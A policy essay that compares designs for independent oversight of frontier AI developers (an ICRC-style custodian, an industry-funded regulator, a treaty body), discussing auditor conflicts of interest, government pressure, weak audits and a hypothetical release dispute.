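The Gujarat experiment is good evidence against relying on professional rules alone when an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor. Gujarat already had auditor rotation and penalties, yet false reports were common. The result is more relevant to the commercial auditors that AI companies may hire to meet new legal duties than to METR, which no developer pays.

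The experiment cannot show which part of the new system worked, because the economists introduced all the parts together. They found weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. A clearinghouse that assigned and paid AI auditors but never rechecked their work would therefore copy only part of the system that succeeded.

AI evaluations would also be harder to recheck than pollution readings in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place and compare it with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test, but repeating it doesn't show that it measures the danger. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare. She added that repeating a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which developers often keep secret.

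Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. But few groups can test a frontier model, and an expert on biological weapons may not be much help in testing a model for deception. A clearinghouse would probably have to identify the evaluators qualified to test for a given risk, then choose among them at random.

The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and audits of AI models is legal. The authorities could close a Gujarat factory that failed to submit an audit, and the regulator often penalised violations it could prove. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Better audits of AI models might produce more accurate reports without changing what developers do, unless somebody has the power to act on those reports.

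### People and politics

Frontier AI is a small field, and evaluators often know or have worked with the people they assess. Many people in the field have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their closeness to the movement and the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

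METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to judging what models can do. The timing is a good defense of that investigation, but it leaves open how METR should handle the tie in its later work at OpenAI. The simplest remedy would be to disclose the tie and exclude the person concerned from that work. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

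The two criticisms of evaluators imply opposite biases. Someone who hopes for a job at OpenAI may go easy on its models, while someone who joined the field out of fear of AI may overestimate the danger. Excluding everyone with either tie would leave few people able to do the work. The Forum's second condition is a more practical remedy, since evaluators with different backgrounds can examine the same company and publish their disagreements.

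Some alternatives would have conflicts of interest of their own. Companies such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems, but they do it for clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs test each other's models. Competitors would have the skill and motivation to find faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them. Developers would also be reluctant to show a rival their next model.

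The political attacks also target proposed laws that would give evaluators more power. In December 2026 Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan for regulating frontier AI "regulatory capture". Large companies sometimes welcome strict rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei's company would help shape the rules and could pay for audits more easily than a start-up could.

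However, some parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture. The plan leaves room for stricter state laws and for lawsuits against companies that comply, which a company trying to capture its regulator would not normally do. It would also give the government the power to block risky training, including Anthropic's. The White House's preferred alternative, in which the industry polices itself, would give the large companies even more control.

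A law could favour Anthropic even if Amodei didn't intend it to. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small developers, and public funding for evaluators would prevent audits from becoming something only rich companies could afford. Whether a law included these provisions would be better evidence for or against capture than Amodei's motives, which outsiders cannot check.

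### Pressure from governments

The Forum's five conditions protect evaluators from companies but not from governments, which may be their hosts, customers or regulators.

There is little public evidence about how governments behave when they want an AI evaluator to reach a different finding, and no case is as well documented as the ICRC's in 1942. The ways a government could apply pressure are clearer. METR receives money from a British government institute and the European AI Office, and either could decline to renew its support after an awkward report. A host government could also threaten an evaluator's tax status or access to secret information.

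Officials can influence findings more quietly by choosing the evaluators. Curi reports a race to determine which evaluators the White House and the companies will accept, and says that some White House officials consider the existing groups too close to the leading AI companies. They may be right, but the same power would let the government choose evaluators for their opinions, and evaluators who want to be chosen have a reason to avoid upsetting officials.

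Secrecy would make it hard to detect an official's request to soften a safety finding. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the Trump administration drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies covered, the government's "trusted partners" or the reasoning behind any result. In August, the American campaign group Protect Democracy filed *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), which sought the framework's full text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. Under such a system, outsiders would have no earlier version of a finding to compare with the final one.

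Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers. But that risk is a weaker reason to hide the evaluators' identities and standards. Publishing both would give critics something to check the results against, though it would not prevent private pressure.

The proposed clearinghouse would reduce developers' influence but could increase the government's. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so they want private auditors under federal oversight instead of government testers. But an administration that controlled accreditation could still threaten a firm whose findings it disliked. Fixed terms for the clearinghouse's leaders might not help much if a president could dismiss them anyway. Funding from several governments, like the ICRC's, would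 limit any one government's control over an evaluator's budget, but it wouldn't stop a host government from using its laws against the evaluator.

### When assessment protects the company

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required employers to have AI hiring tools audited. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

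A company can benefit from a weak audit, even one done by honest evaluators, because few people read past the announcement. It can truthfully say that independent experts examined its model, even if they saw only one part of the training and could not publish their results on its most advanced systems. Regulators might then see less need to investigate, and a court might treat the audit as evidence that the company had taken reasonable care.

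Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the warning and also signed the Forum's letter, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted standards for measurement, a way to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails a check, and a requirement that the company fix the fault. She said the evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" without a clear division of responsibilities.

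## Which parts of the Red Cross model fit AI?

An ICRC delegate, like an outside tester at an AI company, cannot force anyone to behave better. Some armies have still improved their treatment of prisoners after ICRC visits, partly because they had their own reasons to cooperate. AI developers have different reasons, and their models are harder to inspect than prisons.

### What would a developer gain?

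An army that spares its prisoners hopes the enemy will do the same, and it usually gives up little of military value. But a developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers, and would mainly gain time in return. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes AI's risks more acute. If every company has to finish the same tests, none loses ground to the others by doing so. Developers also have some reason to want their rivals to be cautious, because an alarming model at one company can bring restrictions on others, as those imposed in the United States in summer 2026 suggest.

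The comparison with prisoners of war fails when one side breaks the rules. A government can put pressure on an enemy that mistreats its captured soldiers by refusing a prisoner exchange. If a rival skips a safety test, a developer can respond in kind only by skipping the test too, which makes everyone less safe. Developers also don't all expect to gain from common rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was ahead when he asked for a slowdown. A company that is behind has less to gain from one, and Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against a standards body.

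*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which proposes an industry-funded regulator, relies on a more selfish motive. Each rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one company will usually want it enforced against the rest. A custodian could therefore receive plenty of complaints, but a developer would probably report only violations of rules that burden its competitors more than itself.

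A custodian could do more by making conditional promises possible. A developer might accept a burdensome limit if it knew its rivals were keeping to it too, but no developer will open its systems to a competitor to prove compliance. An outsider with access to every developer's systems could tell each one only whether the others were complying. This is the closest AI equivalent to the ICRC's tracing work, in which each side needs information it cannot easily ask the enemy for. The technical means for this are not ready. According to Gardels in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for research on ways to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets.

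Other services would be easier to provide. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A custodian could tell them who is qualified and what an audit should cover. A consulting firm can sell much of the same advice, but only a body that all the developers trust can tell each of them what the others are doing.

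Even that service might conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Thomas wants Congress to make an exception for coordination on safety. Until it does, he suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the companies from antitrust liability.

### Rules that outlast the tests

States still use the main rules on prisoners of war that they wrote in 1949, but an AI test can be out of date within months. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, while international standard-setting tends to be slow. It also gets slower as more countries take part. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared two rounds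 of trade talks. The 19 countries that agreed to cut tariffs in 1947 took eight months, while the 125 parties in the round that began in 1986 took 91.

The Geneva Conventions have lasted partly because many of their rules state a duty and leave the details open. The ban on exposing prisoners to "public curiosity" now covers social media, though its wording hasn't changed. An AI norm could work the same way. It might forbid developers from releasing a model above a danger threshold until outsiders have checked the safeguards, while experts revise the threshold and the tests as needed.

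Thomas proposes that a public supervisor control those revisions. His rules would at first apply to any company with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a threshold that only a handful of models exceed. The supervisor would later replace this threshold with a measure of what models can do. Thomas gives the supervisor this job because the companies already covered would be tempted to set the threshold to suit themselves.

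The ICRC's working methods are too slow for AI. It spent nearly ten years on its study of customary law and five on its latest Commentary. An AI custodian would have to say within days whether a model had crossed a threshold, give its reasons, and correct itself publicly if new evidence proved it wrong. The custodian would also find it harder to build authority. Judges rely on the ICRC's study partly because earlier judges did, and there is little time for that kind of support to build when an interpretation lasts only six months.

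An AI custodian would also have less law to work with than the ICRC. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways international rules on AI may develop: lawyers reinterpret old rules, states amend them, or states create new ones. The ICRC can reinterpret the law of war for autonomous weapons, but there is no comparable body of old law on how to train or release a frontier model.

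### A few companies instead of every state

The small number of frontier developers would make monitoring much easier. The ICRC visits far too many prisons to keep delegates in each one, while an AI custodian could keep a permanent team at every leading company. Companies also have to obey courts in a way that states do not. A legislature could give the custodian a right of entry and punish a company that refused, which is stronger legal backing than the ICRC has ever had. Britain has not done this, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in British regulation.

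Having only a few companies to monitor also gives each one more power over the custodian. If a government expels the ICRC, the organization can keep working in dozens of other countries. An AI custodian that lost access to one company might be unable to monitor the most dangerous model in existence.

The list also has to include developers outside the United States. Thomas would make foreign companies follow the American rules without giving them a vote or a board seat, because he thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help write those rules or test an American model's hacking abilities. He is probably right about Congress, but China would hardly see the resulting body as neutral.

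A custodian based outside both countries might have a better chance. The Venice meeting showed that leading scientists from China and the West can agree on a text, though they could not commit their governments to it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still make the decisive choices in this field, even when companies and campaigners join the talks. A custodian would therefore need the consent of governments as well as companies to work in both countries.

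### Inspecting a danger that nobody fully understands

When ICRC delegates found naked prisoners in dark cells at Abu Ghraib, the officer in charge did not dispute what they had seen. AI evaluators and developers, however, can disagree in good faith about what a test result means. The scientists in Venice wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

Under one proposal, developers of the most advanced systems would submit a "safety case", a detailed argument that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low. It would also describe the company's incentives and who is accountable for what. Independent experts could look for weaknesses in the argument. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas ICRC delegates have to find the abuse themselves. But the developer knows its model better than any reviewer, so it could write a persuasive case for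 a dangerous one. The experts would still need enough access to test the developer's claims.

A company's conduct is easier to check than a model's risks. Evaluators can find out whether the company ran the tests it had promised, kept its safeguards on during training, or overruled worried staff. The ICRC's methods suit this work well, especially private interviews and repeat visits. They would let a custodian report that a company had broken a promise, but not that a model was safe. The custodian would have to state this limit clearly, since many readers would take a report with no complaints as proof of safety.

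### Whom does silence protect?

The ICRC keeps its findings private mainly so that it can go on visiting prisoners. At an AI company, the people most like those prisoners are the employees who talk to evaluators, because the company knows who they are and can punish them. A custodian should protect these employees' names as carefully as the ICRC protects a prisoner's.

A dangerous model could harm members of the public who have never heard of it, and they cannot protect themselves or press for a delay if the custodian keeps quiet. The ICRC's rules allow it to condemn a violation publicly only if doing so is in the interest of the people affected. A custodian that applied this condition to AI would usually have to publish, though it could leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

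Developers might answer that evaluators who publish will lose access. That is a real danger while access is voluntary, but a legal right of access would remove most of it. The ICRC has to be more careful about publishing because no court can make a warring government let delegates into its prisons.

Private persuasion also takes time. The ICRC can repeat a complaint at its next visit, and some prisoners may still benefit. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so a warning that arrives a month later may be useless.

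### Three designs

An ICRC-type custodian would be a private body outside the industry. No developer or government would choose its members, and its money would come from many sources. It would interpret safety promises, place evaluators inside companies by agreement and publish their conclusions. It could not fine a company or block a model. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, also considered an organisation with members from outside government that would set international standards and perhaps monitor compliance with them.

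Thomas describes an industry-funded regulator under public supervision in much more detail than the companies have. Membership would be compulsory, and the rules would have the force of law. Independent members of the board would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each new independent member would need majority support from both groups. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the regulator. These companies would pass the charge on to all their customers, so no single developer would control much of the budget.

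Thomas wants the regulator to have a private board because the US president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The ICRC's Assembly chooses its own members to keep governments out for a similar reason. But under Thomas's proposal, a government agency would supervise the regulator, approve its rules and budget, and be able to veto candidates for its board, so a president could still put pressure on the regulator. He tries to limit this pressure with public comment and court review.

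Some critics object to giving private bodies this much power. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cautiously supports the idea but mentions an earlier Examiner article that criticized such regulators as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". This objection largely would not apply to an ICRC-type custodian, because such a body could not punish anyone.

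A treaty body would represent states. Ho and colleagues suggest that it could set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. With the mildest monitoring, governments would report on themselves. The body might also check each country's regulation, as international aviation and shipping organisations do, or even inspect large data centres. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it would be to get states to agree. They might fear that others would cheat secretly, or that inspectors would expose their secrets to an enemy.

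Members could give other states a reason to join by refusing to import AI from countries that did not meet the standards. Ho and colleagues compare this to closing a country's airspace to flights from places without international certification. But Cihon and colleagues argue that a central body probably has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Their example is the Paris climate agreement, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate.

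### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company plans to release a model in seven days. It has promised to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that can break into well-protected networks on its own. An evaluator working inside the company finds that the model can do this. The company disagrees because the evaluator gave the model tools that ordinary customers would not have. The table shows how each design would probably handle this case.

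| Question | ICRC-type custodian | Industry-funded regulator | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see the finding? | The company and the custodian, then the government | The regulator's staff, and its board and supervisor on appeal | The national authority, and the treaty body later |
| Who interprets the threshold? | The custodian, without binding the company | The regulator, subject to appeal | The national authority, using agreed standards |
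| Who may publish? | The custodian, after a short time for redactions | Whoever the law allows | Mainly the national government |
| Who can stop the release? | The company, or a government with the legal power | The regulator or its supervisor | The national government |

The custodian could not follow the ICRC's usual practice of talking privately for months, because the talks would end long after the release. Its agreement with the company would need a timetable. For example, the company might have two days to reply, the government would learn of the dispute on the third day, and the public would read the conclusion before the release. The company could still go ahead with the release, but it might decide to wait because customers and officials would know about the finding. It might also refuse to admit the evaluator next time.

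The industry-funded regulator would have more power. In Thomas's plan, a model has to pass safety tests before anyone uses it, even inside the company. The company could contest a failure in settlement talks, then before an adjudicator, the regulator's board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. Thomas does not say whether the release would have to wait for these appeals. If it did not, the company could release the model before the dispute was resolved.

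The regulator might also have nothing to enforce, because the company's promise might be stricter than the regulator's own threshold. A model could pass the official tests but fall short of the promise, and the regulator could act only if the law also required companies to keep their promises, as California's does. Board members with ties to rival developers would have to stay out of the case, because they might otherwise learn about a competitor's unreleased model.

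A treaty body would probably hear of the dispute too late to affect the release. Under the Venice proposal, developers would answer to their own country's authorities, and the international body would make sure that each country had adequate rules. The scientists suggested that states could require independent experts to approve the safety case for a sufficiently capable model. In a country that did this, the release would have to wait for their approval. Elsewhere, the treaty body could do little more than criticise the government afterwards or ask other countries to keep the model out.

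Lawmakers can combine parts of these designs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that two of the American bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent organisations to check models but let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so officials would learn immediately what the evaluators found. But the evaluators would presumably need those officials' permission to publish, which the officials might refuse if they wanted the model released. An independent evaluator could warn the public if the law protected its right to do so.

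### Would a private custodian delay binding law?

Politicians might use a private custodian as an excuse not to legislate. Lawfare reported in April 2026 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety, even if that slowed progress. A government under such pressure could claim that the custodian was already dealing with the problem. After the six companies signed the White House Accord, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The companies' later pledge to hire auditors is also voluntary, and Stan notes that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. Cihon and colleagues warn that a weak institution can survive and get in the way of a better one.

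It is hard to show that the accord delayed a law. The White House's plan for a supervised regulator had already stalled before the signing. Within ten weeks of the signing, members of Congress proposed the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest AI bills so far. Neither has passed, but the accord evidently did not stop lawmakers from proposing legislation.

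Private work can also lead to law. The ICRC visited prisoners of war before any treaty provided for it, and states later wrote the practice into the Geneva Conventions. Similarly, AI developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and California then required large developers to publish and follow one.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on the Californian law, explains that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which the state can check and use to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A custodian could add to that evidence by publishing cases where a promise was too vague to apply or a company refused access.

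Preparation can go on too long, though. The ICRC had a draft convention on civilians in 1934, but states did not adopt one until 1949. A custodian might also come to like the absence of a law, because everyone then depends on its opinion. Companies that run their own standards body have an even stronger reason to put off legislation, which could cost them money and delay their products.

Thomas would give his industry regulator a deadline. If it failed to propose an adequate rule in time, the government would write one itself. Legislators could put similar pressure on developers that work with a private custodian by setting a date after which voluntary access would become compulsory. The custodian would still be useful in the meantime, since several generations of models could appear before a new law took full effect.
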